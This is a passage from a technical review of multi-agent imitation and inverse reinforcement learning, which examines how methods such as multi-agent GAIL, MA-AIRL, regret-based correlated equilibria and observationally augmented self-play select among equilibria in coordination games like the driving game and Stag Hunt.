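Suppose the experts in the driving game always keep left and the inverse operator returns the true payoffs. Each convention has an entropy of 0, while the equilibrium in which both drivers toss a coin has an entropy of $2\log 2$, about 1.39. The forward operator therefore returns the coin-toss equilibrium, which is the worst one in the game and gives each driver 0.5 instead of the experts' 1. It also returns the worst equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, the mixed one, where each hunter earns 0.75.

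The highest-entropy equilibrium is unique in each game, so the true payoffs satisfy the theorem's condition as worded. The proof solves each player's problem with the other players fixed to the experts' policies, combines the solutions into an equilibrium of the whole game, and concludes that the forward operator must return this equilibrium. But the condition doesn't guarantee that last step, which follows only if the game has no other equilibrium or the experts play the highest-entropy one.

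The proof also treats two kinds of equilibrium as the same. With an entropy bonus, solving the separate problems gives a logit equilibrium, but the forward operator returns a Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt at temperature 1, the hunters choose Stag 94% of the time at the logit equilibrium and 25% of the time at the most random Nash equilibrium. The difference does not affect the algorithm, because its derivation sets $\beta$ to zero.

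### Training against discriminators

A learner that has only records of the experts' play cannot test a new policy alongside the experts. Song and colleagues therefore compare play among the learned policies with play among the experts. They prove that with $\beta = 0$ and GAIL's choice of penalty, this comparison has the same solution as the one in the theorem, which is the experts' joint policy.

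Each player has a *discriminator* $D_i(s,a_i)$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learned policy and not from the experts. The discriminators and policies have opposite aims:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D} \sum_i \Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big] + \mathbb E_{\pi^E}\big[\log(1 - D_i(s,a_i))\big]\Big).$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies in the environment and collect a batch of play.
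2. Draw a batch from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust each discriminator to tell the two batches apart.
4. Adjust each policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log D_i$ as the player's payoff.

In the driving game, if the experts keep left and the learned drivers still choose sides with equal probability, the best discriminator gives Left a probability of $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$ of coming from the learned policy, and gives Right a probability of 1. A driver receives $\log 3$, about 1.1, for Left and 0 for Right, whatever the other driver does. Both learn to keep left, and the discriminators end at 1/2 because the learned behaviour now matches the experts'. The true payoffs are the same under either convention, but the discriminators' payoffs favour the recorded one because they are derived from the records. Song and colleagues also start from cloned policies to reduce exploration, which places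 the search near the demonstrated equilibrium.

This works less well with pooled data, such as the 80/20 pool of Left and Right records. Two drivers who independently keep left 80% of the time will fool both discriminators perfectly, although they often choose different sides. For agents who share a payoff, Song and colleagues also offer a centralised version that treats the group as one agent. Its discriminator sees both actions, so it would detect the mismatches. By GAIL's measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the pool is 0.144 from the independent drivers but only 0.075 from drivers who always keep left, so training should favour the more common convention. Separate discriminators could also detect a mismatch if it led to a state that the experts never visit, such as a crash.

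Adversarial imitation also has trouble with states that the demonstrations never visit. If a player defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma during training, every action in the resulting state looks equally unlike the demonstrations. The discriminators therefore give the other player no extra reward for punishing the defector, and the learned policies can be as exploitable as cloned ones.

### The 2018 experiments

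Song and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world of simple moving agents, with 100 to 400 recorded episodes of 50 steps each and five random seeds. In cooperative communication, a speaker that cannot move tells a listener which landmark to approach. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks. The table gives average rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

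| | Communication, 200 episodes | Communication, 400 episodes | Navigation, 200 episodes | Navigation, 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −6.22 | −6.22 | −13.50 | −13.50 |
| Centralised | −7.11 | −7.09 | −23.10 | −15.30 |
| One discriminator per agent | −8.06 | −7.34 | −25.61 | −15.55 |
| Behavioural cloning | −13.25 | −10.00 | −43.10 | −25.83 |

Song and colleagues describe the centralised method's communication score at 200 episodes as expert-level. Random policies scored −62.49, so the method closed about 98% of the gap between random play and the experts. Cloning closed 93% of that gap with twice as many demonstrations.

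Navigation has several solutions, because three agents can divide three landmarks in six ways. But the same formula controlled the experts in every recording, so the learner never had to learn from groups that divided the landmarks by different rules.

In the two competitive tasks, Song and colleagues matched each learned policy against a cloned opponent. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary blocks it. The agent averaged 28.73 when trained with one discriminator per agent and 24.22 when trained by cloning, but the standard deviation between episodes was about 20. Even a clear win over a clone would not show how much a well-trained opponent could gain, which the Nash gap measures.

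In the last task, walking robots carried a long plank. They learned from ten demonstrations recorded on flat ground with heavier weights, then had to cross bumpy ground with lighter ones. They failed 26.2% of the time with centralised multi-agent GAIL and 39.8% with cloning. The difference shows the value of practising in the new environment, which cloning does not do, but it has little to do with choosing an equilibrium.

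### An equilibrium defined by sampling

A discriminator that converges to 1/2 everywhere contains no information about payoffs. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) changes the method so that it recovers payoffs as well as policies. This version, MA-AIRL, replaces Nash equilibrium with a new concept, the *logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium*.

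In a one-shot game, the players start from any joint action and take turns to choose again. Player $i$ sees the others' current actions and picks a new one with probability

$$\Pr(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\, r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the inverse of the temperature. Every action always has some chance, so the long-run frequencies of the joint actions do not depend on the start. Those frequencies are the equilibrium. In a logit equilibrium each player replies to the others' probabilities, but here each replies to their actual actions, so the players' choices can be correlated. For a game with many steps, the construction works backwards from the last one and includes the value of later play.

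If the players share a payoff $r$, as in both small games, the frequency of a joint action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\, r(a))$.

| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: both Left | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| Driving: both Right | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| Stag Hunt: both Stag | 81.0% | 99.97% |
| Stag Hunt: both Hare | 11.0% | 0.03% |

The process always selects a single distribution, which may not correspond to one Nash equilibrium. In the driving game it mixes the two conventions evenly, and in the Stag Hunt it favours (Stag, Stag) even if the experts hunt hare. Yu and colleagues assume that the experts are at a unique equilibrium of this kind under some unknown payoffs. To explain drivers who always keep left, the learner would therefore have to infer that they prefer the left side, even though they only want to drive on the same side as each other.

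The distribution is unique only because the players make mistakes. With exact best replies, two drivers who started on the left would stay there forever. At $\lambda = 10$, a driver leaves a shared convention about once in 22,000 turns, so a short run would usually show only one convention, even though the equilibrium is an even mixture of both.

If the players' payoffs conflict, the result can also depend on the order of turns. In matching pennies at $\lambda = 1$, player 1 chooses the matching side with probability 0.88, and player 2 chooses the non-matching side with probability 0.88. The coins match 12% of the time if player 2 always moves last in a round, and 88% if player 1 does. At the game's only Nash equilibrium, they match half the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the individual choice rules may not be consistent with any single joint distribution, and cite work showing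 that the sampling still behaves well when the rules are nearly consistent with one.

### Recovering payoffs

Yu and colleagues would like to choose the payoffs that make the recorded joint actions most probable, but there is usually no formula for the long-run frequencies. They use a *pseudolikelihood* instead, which multiplies together the probabilities of each player's action given the others' actions. In logarithms, the learner maximises

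$$\sum_{(s,a)}\sum_i \log \Pr(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s;\, r_i)$$

over the demonstrations. They prove that with enough data this leads to the same payoffs as the full likelihood, provided the demonstrations are independent samples from the equilibrium they define.

The objective does not distinguish between the conventions. Suppose the learner knows that both drivers get $\theta$ for matching and 0 otherwise, but does not know the value of $\theta$. For any value of $\theta$, a record of drivers keeping left has the same pseudolikelihood as an equally long record of drivers keeping right. The learner therefore infers the same $\theta$ from both records, and solving the inferred game gives the same even mixture of left and right.

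In practice MA-AIRL also trains discriminators, but gives them a particular form:

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + \pi_i(a_i \mid s)}, \qquad f_i = g_i + \gamma\,h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

$D_i$ is the probability that the behaviour came from the experts, $g_i$ is the estimated payoff, and $h_i$ accounts for added payoff terms that leave incentives unchanged. When the policy matches the experts, $D_i$ is still 1/2, but $f_i$ now equals the log of the experts' action probability, so the discriminator retains some information.

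In the theory, a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, but in the algorithm as written, $g_i$ depends only on the state and the player's own action. In the driving game, this would produce a payoff for keeping left, so the learner would reproduce the demonstrated convention. But a driver with that payoff would also keep left where everyone else keeps right.

With 200 demonstrations, MA-AIRL scored −47.5 in navigation, compared with −52.8 for multi-agent GAIL and −43.2 for the experts. In communication, both methods were within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. In keep-away, Yu and colleagues used a harder test than Song and colleagues, because the opponents were experts rather than clones. The expert agent scored −6.80 against the expert adversary and −7.37 against the MA-AIRL adversary. If the adversary gains roughly what the agent loses, the expert adversary could have done better by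 playing as MA-AIRL's did, which suggests that the demonstrations did not come from an exact equilibrium.

The payoff estimates also improved. The table shows their correlation with the true payoffs, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Task | Multi-agent GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Communication | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Keep-away, average of both sides | 0.45 | 0.69 |

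In navigation, GAIL's correlation started high and fell during training, as one would expect from discriminators that approach 1/2.

A payoff function can correlate highly with the true one and still have the wrong equilibria, which is the error that matters most in a game. For example, suppose a payoff function for Stag Hunt gives a hunter 1 for Stag and 0 for Hare, whatever the partner does. Over the play of experts at temperature 1, its correlation with the true payoff is 0.69, the same as MA-AIRL's in keep-away, but (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues likewise stress that payoffs can explain observed behaviour and still lead to poor strategies.

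### Adversarial and deep methods since 2019

Much of the later adversarial work has focused on stabilizing training with more agents. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) follows this line of work in traffic simulation. PS-GAIL made multi-agent driving feasible by giving all the vehicles the same policy and discriminator. Symphony addressed the vehicles' tendency to behave alike by adding separate goals for each driver and a search over possible continuations.

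Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, found another source of instability. A discriminator that takes a car's whole surroundings as input may give a well-driven car a low score because two of its neighbours have collided. The number of such irrelevant interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours. DecompGAIL therefore scores each car's behaviour relative to the road and to each neighbour, and leaves out interactions between neighbours. It also rewards each car for how realistically nearby cars drive.

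The pairwise scores would expose two drivers who keep to different sides of the road, which a discriminator given only one driver's action cannot do. The road map might also give every driver the same cue to the local convention. Guo and colleagues tested neither possibility. They measured the realism of simulated traffic on a 2025 benchmark, where DecompGAIL achieved the best results, but not what a driver could gain by deviating. The traffic survey calls counterfactual validity the most fundamental concern about multi-agent imitation. Simulated drivers may look realistic in ordinary traffic and still react wrongly to a car that does something no recorded car did.

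*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds rotated and mirrored copies of each demonstration to reduce the number needed, for both multi-agent GAIL and MA-AIRL. In tests, real robots travelled 13% less to gather and 17% less to catch a prey than with plain MA-AIRL. The method assumes that the experts' policies are symmetric, which is reasonable for robots gathering in an open space but not for drivers following a convention. The mirror image of two cars keeping left is two cars keeping right, so mirrored copies would turn a record of one convention into an even mix of both. The theory also requires the experts' joint policy to be optimal under a single payoff function, which excludes experts at a poor equilibrium such as (Hare, Hare).

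*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the discriminators. Its method, MAMQL, learns the long-run value of each agent's own actions, averaged over what the others do, and the agent chooses by the logit formula. The table shows average returns in a gem-collecting game, a cooking game and a road junction with four cars.

| | Gems | Cooking | Junction |
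|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MA-AIRL's poor results show how much these methods depend on the task and the implementation. Haynam and colleagues note that the demonstrations in these environments may contain different equilibria, but each environment's data came from one set of trained experts. The gem game would have suited a test of equilibrium selection. Each agent can collect gems of its own colour by itself for 1 point, or both agents can stand on purple gems at the same time for 6 points each. As in the Stag Hunt, going for purple is useless if the partner never does. Haynam and colleagues gave the experts extra rewards for approaching purple gems, so the demonstrations show the better outcome. They could have trained a second group of experts to ignore purple gems, then checked whether MAMQL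 reproduced each group's behaviour when trained on that group's demonstrations.

None of these studies makes that comparison. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes iMA-IL, a variant of GAIL that aims for policies that are best responses from every state, but a game can have several equilibria of that kind too. The deep method in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* does aim to reduce the Nash gap, by asking the experts for more actions. It was tested on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4, two-player zero-sum games in which the choice of equilibrium does not matter.

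Researchers recognised the related problem of pooled demonstrations soon after GAIL appeared. *InfoGAIL* (2017) points out that the original method assumes a single expert, and adds a latent variable to the policy. Because the policy could ignore this variable, training also rewards the policy for behaviour from which the variable can be recovered. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still lists demonstrations with several modes of behaviour as a key limitation of GAIL. Dong and colleagues later tried using diffusion policies to learn from such demonstrations when several agents have to coordinate.

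## Correlated equilibria and selection rules fixed in advance

Correlated equilibria, unlike Nash equilibria, always form a convex set, so a learner can select a single one with a tie-break such as maximum entropy. A learner can also get a single answer by assuming that the experts chose their equilibrium by a known rule, such as picking the one with the highest total payoff.

### The correlated equilibria of the driving game

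Let $p_{LR}$ be the probability that a mediator sends driver 1 left and driver 2 right, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. A driver told to keep left has no reason to disobey if the other driver is at least as likely to have been told left as right. Applying this to both drivers and both instructions gives four inequalities:

$$p_{LL} \ge p_{LR}, \qquad p_{LL} \ge p_{RL}, \qquad p_{RR} \ge p_{LR}, \qquad p_{RR} \ge p_{RL}.$$

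The conditions that define a correlated equilibrium are linear, so the average of any two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) uses a general formula for the corners of the set of correlated equilibria. The driving game has five corners, and every correlated equilibrium of the game is a mixture of them.

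| Corner | Both Left | Both Right | Left, Right | Right, Left | Drivers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent coin tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |
| Three outcomes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 67% |
| Three outcomes, mirrored | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 67% |

In the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, the players choose sides by independent coin tosses, and half of all encounters fail. Maximizing entropy selects this equilibrium whichever side the experts keep to, so entropy alone does no better here than the highest-entropy Nash rule behind multi-agent GAIL. The demonstrations have to restrict which equilibria can be selected.

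### Regret no higher than the experts'

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, proposed such a restriction for one-shot games. They assume that a player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights $w$. Under a deviation $f$, the player switches from one action to another whenever the mediator recommends the first. The *regret* for $f$ is the player's expected gain from using it. This equals $w \cdot r_f(\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the distribution over joint actions and $r_f(\sigma)$ is the vector of expected changes in the features.

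Since the weights are unknown, the method requires the predicted distribution $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the demonstrations $\tilde\sigma$ under any weights at all:

$$\max_f\, w \cdot r_f(\hat\sigma) \;\le\; \max_f\, w \cdot r_f(\tilde\sigma) \qquad \text{for every } w.$$

This looks like infinitely many conditions, but Waugh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear ones. For each deviation $f$ there must be weights $\eta_{fg} \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

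$$r_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, r_g(\tilde\sigma).$$

Each predicted list of changes must be an average of the demonstrated lists. Distributions that meet these conditions are called *inverse correlated equilibria*, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy. If the experts are at a correlated equilibrium, the prediction is one too, and the learner does not need to learn the payoffs.

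But a cap on regret does not determine which equilibrium to choose. Suppose the payoff itself is the only feature, so that the learner knows the payoff table up to scale, and all the demonstrations show both drivers keeping left. A driver who disobeyed an instruction to go left would lose 1, and no driver was ever told to go right, so the demonstrated regrets are −1 and 0. If each driver instead chose a side by an independent coin toss, every regret would be 0, which is within that range. The most random prediction is therefore still independent coin tosses, just as it would be without the demonstrations.

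In a longer version of *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) acknowledge that their assumption leaves players indifferent between correlated equilibria. They offer two stricter assumptions. One also preserves each player's expected payoff, and the other compares each deviation only with itself, so every regret must match. The table shows the predictions under each assumption in the two small games.

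| Requirement | Driving, experts both Left | Stag Hunt, experts both Hare |
|---|---|---|
| No more regret than the experts | each outcome 25% | both Hare 43%, both Stag 28%, mismatch 29% |
| The same expected payoffs too | both Left 50%, both Right 50% | both Hare 50%, both Stag 17%, mismatch 33% |
| The same regret for every deviation | both Left | both Hare |

The first requirement would give the same Stag Hunt prediction even if the experts had always hunted stag, and each hunter would then earn about 1.27 instead of the experts' 3. Preserving payoffs closes this gap but still allows the wrong convention. Only the last version returns what the experts did in both games. The original requirement also leaves only (Left, Left) if each joint action has its own feature, but the number of features then grows as fast as the payoff table.

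The prediction is a distribution over joint actions, so the learned players need a shared signal to carry it out. If the drivers in the second row choose their sides independently, they again match only half the time. Waugh and colleagues give a traffic light as an example of a signal, and point out that players can also come to correlate their actions by adapting to one another over many rounds. Players in two-player constant-sum games don't need a signal. If the experts in such a game are at a Nash equilibrium, each player can follow their own part of the prediction independently, and the result is also a Nash equilibrium.

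### Computing the prediction

Working with the probabilities directly would be slow in large games, so Waugh and colleagues solve the dual problem, which has one list of weights $\theta_f$ for each deviation:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_f \max_g\, \theta_f \cdot r_g(\tilde\sigma) \;+\; \log \sum_a \exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f \cdot r_f(a)\Big).$$

The prediction is then

$$\hat\sigma(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f \cdot r_f(a)\Big),$$

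so a joint action is unlikely if players would gain by deviating from it. In the driving game with every weight equal to 1, each match is about 55 times as likely as each mismatch. Training repeatedly computes the prediction, compares its regrets with the demonstrated ones and adjusts the weights.

Their main test is a game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home. It has 16,384 joint actions but only 84 ways to replace one driver's route by another, and with four features that makes 336 weights. The data requirement is modest for the same reason. To estimate every regret to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, measured relative to the largest possible regret and the size of the payoff weights, it is enough to observe

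$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|\Phi|\,K}{\eta}$$

rounds, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of deviations, $K$ the number of features and $\eta$ the failure probability. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this is about 1,900 rounds. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of joint actions but add only about 30 rounds. The bound covers how much players could gain by deviating, and says nothing about how close the prediction is to the experts' own equilibrium. It also applies to one-shot games, which have no unvisited states of the kind behind Tang and colleagues' lower bound.

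### Predicting drivers, students and hotels

In the routing game, the demonstrations came from a correlated equilibrium chosen to make the drivers' total payoff nearly as high as possible. The regret-based method was close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting joint actions took about 10,000 observations to overtake it, but eventually did so because counting converges to the true distribution. According to the 2013 version, the regret-based method cannot converge to that distribution without further constraints, even with more data, because it does not represent the preference for a high total payoff.

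Waugh and colleagues also used the learned regrets to predict play in games they had not observed. They assume that if the experts have little to gain by deviating in the old game under some weights, players also have little to gain in the new game under the same weights. They allow some violation because there may be no distribution that satisfies this exactly. They tested four changes: a new road, an eighth driver, a fuel shortage and roadworks. The prediction error was between 2.97 and 3.48, against 3.35 to 4.18 for logistic regression on the same features. The error was about 6.8 for uniform play and about 2.7 for the true behaviour. The method does not need to solve the new game for an equilibrium, but when the regrets allow several distributions, it relies on entropy to choose among them.

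The longer version adds two sets of real decisions. In a laboratory game where four students repeatedly chose whether to enter a market, the method predicted better than logistic regression when the expected payoff was the only feature. The advantage narrowed once both methods used features that summarised earlier rounds, and logistic regression did better when there was little data.

The other data set covers six hotel chains opening and closing hotels in 40 Texas counties. Waugh and colleagues matched both payoffs and regrets here, and their method's error was 6.3% lower than that of a model that ignores the features. The reduction was 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a method that treats each chain as a lone decision-maker. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act. The differences came entirely from predicting *which* chain would act, which is what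 remains undetermined when an entry game has several equilibria. The improvement is small, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of it comes from payoffs and how much from the selection rule.

### When the payoffs are the goal

The condition for a correlated equilibrium multiplies probabilities by payoffs, so it is linear in either one when the other is known. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) use this linearity in *Inverse Game Theory* to infer payoffs in *succinct* games, where a few parameters determine the whole payoff table. For example, if ten players each have two actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of two neighbours, there are 8 payoffs to infer per player instead of 1,024.

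For most succinct games in the literature, a learner that knows who affects whom can use a linear program to find, in polynomial time, payoffs that explain the observed equilibrium. This works for Nash equilibria too, even though they are hard to compute, because the learner only has to explain an equilibrium it has observed, as in Goktas and colleagues' method.

If the learner also has to infer the structure, the problem becomes NP-hard. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this with a logic puzzle in which each clause can be true in three ways. They turn each clause into a game with three candidate networks, so that choosing a network means choosing which part of the clause is true. Payoffs that fit all the games exist only if these choices don't contradict one another.

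Convexity also gives only limited help with selection. Computing *some* correlated equilibrium is easy in these succinct games, but computing the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in many of them. The linear program usually has many solutions, so picking one set of payoffs requires a further criterion, such as simplicity.

### Fitting the mixture as well

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues estimate the correlated equilibrium from the data. They write it as a mixture of the five corners and estimate the mixture weights together with the payoffs by maximum likelihood. In a simulated junction where a signal told each of two drivers to go or wait, their method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly. An earlier method, which only requires the observed frequencies to be roughly a correlated equilibrium, predicted 41.8% correctly.

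The payoff estimates were also more accurate, with an average error of 0.017 in the traffic game against 0.111 for the earlier method. But in a game with a fixed payoff table, this approach has too many unknowns, because the record gives only three independent frequencies and the mixture alone has four free weights. If both drivers always keep left, the first corner fits perfectly whatever the payoff for matching is. The traffic game is more informative because its payoffs vary with the cars' speeds and distances.

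Without a signal, both correlated-equilibrium methods fitted the simulated traffic poorly. A third method reached 72.6% by assuming that each driver replies, with some randomness, to the other's last action. Since both drivers reply at the same time, their actions are independent in the long run. In the driving game, each driver ends up equally likely to choose either side, however random the replies are. Like MA-AIRL, this method could therefore explain a keep-left convention only as a preference for the left side.

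### Assuming the experts' rule

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) instead infer payoffs in two-player Markov games under five possible selection rules, and the observer has to know in advance which rule the players follow. The last two columns show what each rule selects in the small games.

| Rule | What the players choose | Driving game | Stag Hunt |
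|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | the highest total payoff, even if someone would gain by deviating | either convention | (Stag, Stag) |
| Coordination | a Nash equilibrium where each player gets the most the game offers them | either convention | (Stag, Stag) |
| Adversarial | a Nash equilibrium where nobody is hurt if the other player deviates | both toss a coin | the mixed equilibrium |
| Utilitarian correlated | the correlated equilibrium with the highest total | any shared lottery over the two conventions | (Stag, Stag) |
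| Utilitarian Nash | the Nash equilibrium with the highest total | either convention | (Stag, Stag) |

Lin and colleagues state that the solution under each rule is unique whenever it exists. The driving game is a counterexample for every rule except the adversarial one, because its two conventions have the same payoffs. Efficiency can only be used to choose between equilibria whose payoffs differ.

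For the first three rules, linear inequalities describe exactly which payoffs fit the recorded policies, and the method returns the most probable of these under a prior. The coordination rule, for example, requires that no joint action gives either player more than the recorded one, which would exclude the inferred game in which hunters get 5 each from (Hare, Boar). No such inequalities are known for the two utilitarian rules. For these, the method requires only that the recorded policies form an equilibrium, and it favours payoffs that make the equilibrium's total high and close to the best that cooperating players could reach.

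In the tests, two agents crossed a small grid to reach their homes, and the learner knew their exact policies. The table gives the error in the inferred payoffs on the first of two grids, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

| Rule the agents followed | Correct rule assumed | Any Nash equilibrium assumed | Other player treated as scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
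| Coordination | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Utilitarian correlated | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Utilitarian Nash | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

Knowing the rule looks very valuable here, but Lin and colleagues also built in assumptions about the payoffs, such as that they depend mainly on reaching home. Such assumptions made a large difference in their simulated soccer game, where they used the adversarial rule. With the weakest prior, a player who relied on the inferred payoffs never beat one who knew the true payoffs. With the strongest prior, the two won about equally often in all three versions of the game. In all these tests, the learner assumed a rule that the players had actually followed.

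A wrong selection rule can lead the learner to mispredict behaviour or infer the wrong payoffs. Suppose hunters have settled on (Hare, Hare). A learner that knows the payoffs and assumes that experts play the best equilibrium will predict (Stag, Stag), and a newcomer who acts on this prediction gets 0 instead of 1. If the payoffs are unknown, the same assumption implies that a shared hare is worth at least as much as a shared stag, which excludes the true values of 1 and 3. The learner can still reproduce the hunters' behaviour, but it would wrongly conclude that they have nothing to gain from a mediator who could help them coordinate on stag.

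A selection rule is easier to justify when the observer knows how the experts reached their equilibrium. If a dispatcher plans every driver's route to minimise total travel time, a rule based on that total is reasonable. The observer has no such reason to use it if the drivers are following a convention inherited from earlier drivers.

### Testing for efficiency

A learner may be able to check a selection rule against the data before relying on it. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proposes a test for whether a group acts *Pareto-efficiently*, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. Its main example is a radar operator who wants to know whether several drones are working together.

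In their model the agents share a budget, and the price of each kind of action changes from one observation to the next. If $\alpha_t$ lists the prices at time $t$ and $\beta_t^i$ what agent $i$ does, the data pass if there are positive numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$ such that

$$u_s^i - u_t^i \;\le\; \lambda_t^i\, \alpha_t \cdot (\beta_s^i - \beta_t^i) \qquad \text{for all } s, t \text{ and } i.$$

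An agent fails the test if, for example, it chooses A when B was cheaper and later chooses B when A was cheaper. For noisy measurements, Snow and Krishnamurthy give a version of the test that keeps the probability of wrongly rejecting an efficient group at or below a chosen level.

However, each of these inequalities involves only one agent, so drones that never communicate and each spend a fixed share of the budget in their own interest would also pass. Passing therefore shows only that the data are compatible with efficient coordination, though failing is evidence against it. The model also excludes games like the Stag Hunt, because it makes each agent's payoff depend only on its own actions.

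The test has power only because prices change, so a single observation always passes. Similarly, a record containing only (Hare, Hare) is compatible with efficient play, because the hunters might prefer hare.

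## Picking the demonstrated equilibrium of a known game

A learner that already knows the payoffs, or has a simulator that reports them, needs the demonstrations only to identify which equilibrium the experts are playing. It doesn't need to assume a rule for how they chose it. A single newcomer joining existing players, such as a self-driving car trained in simulation, is usually in this position.

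Lerer and Peysakhovich write the ideal as a search for the equilibrium that makes the recorded actions $\mathcal D$ most probable:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \sum_{(s,a_i)\in\mathcal D} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) \text{ for every } i.$$

The constraint can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In one of their games, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and three recorded messages, one per landmark, show which one is in use. A learner who knows the game can work out from those messages how the listener should move, whereas a clone of the listener would have to learn from the records how to reach each landmark from anywhere on the map.

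Listing the equilibria and comparing their likelihoods works only in small games. With thirty junctions instead of ten, the road network has over a billion pure equilibria. A strict comparison is also fragile. A pure equilibrium gives zero probability to any action outside it, so one mistake by an expert would rule out the right equilibrium. Practical methods therefore search for a single equilibrium in the ordinary way and use the data to guide the search.

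### Self-play guided by observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich first analyse a simple search in which two players take turns choosing the best reply to each other's current policy. The starting policies use the recorded action in every recorded state and are random elsewhere. The data affect only these starting policies, so the search can stop only at an equilibrium of the original game.

Their theorem concerns the *basin of attraction* of the experts' equilibrium, the set of random starts from which the process ends there. If best replies always converge and the game has *strategic complements*, overwriting never shrinks the basin, and there is at least one state where overwriting with a recorded action strictly enlarges it. Strategic complements means that when one player follows a convention in more states, the other player's best reply also follows it in at least as many. The theorem covers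 two players and pure, mutually incompatible equilibria, and it does not quantify how much the data help.

An example with five junctions on one road shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each of two drivers plans a side for every junction in advance, and changing sides between junctions carries such a large penalty that the best reply is always to stay on the side the other driver's plan uses more often. Starting from a random plan, best replies lead to the all-left equilibrium half the time. If the starting plan is set to left at one recorded junction and is random elsewhere, the chance rises to 69%. It is 88% with two recorded junctions and 100% with three, although a clone would still have to guess at the other two. The data help much less at ten unconnected junctions, where the chance of reaching the demonstrated equilibrium starts at 1 in 1,024 and only doubles with each recorded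 junction.

A neural network has no separate entry for each state to overwrite, so Lerer and Peysakhovich's practical method, *observationally augmented self-play* (OSP), keeps the data in play during training. Each agent learns by reinforcement learning against the others and maximises

$$V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}} + \lambda \sum_{(s,a_i)\in\mathcal D_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal D_i$ holds player $i$'s recorded actions and $\lambda$ sets their weight.

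This sum can have equilibria that the game itself lacks. Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example with five agents who each choose A or B and earn 1 for every other agent who makes the same choice. The pure equilibria are all A and all B. If the data force one agent to choose A, it also becomes an equilibrium for the other four to choose B. Each of the four earns 3 and would earn 1 by switching, while the forced agent earns nothing and cannot switch. Gradually reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training fixes this, though a constant $\lambda = 1$ caused no visible problems in their experiments.

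The data term can also remove unwanted equilibria. Suppose every driver in the records keeps left, and each driver maximises the expected payoff plus $\lambda \log p$, where $p$ is that driver's probability of keeping left. At $\lambda = 0.1$, there is still an equilibrium in which both drivers usually keep right, each keeping left only 14% of the time. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/8, the only equilibrium is for both drivers always to keep left.

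### Traffic, signals and a stag on a grid

In all three of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, a newcomer joined a group of trained agents after seeing a few of their actions. In the traffic game, an agent gains 1 for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. With self-play alone, chance determines which side of the road agents learn to drive on. Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) learned the group's side from twenty recorded actions, two from each of the ten agents. Behavioral cloning on the same twenty actions did not produce competent drivers.

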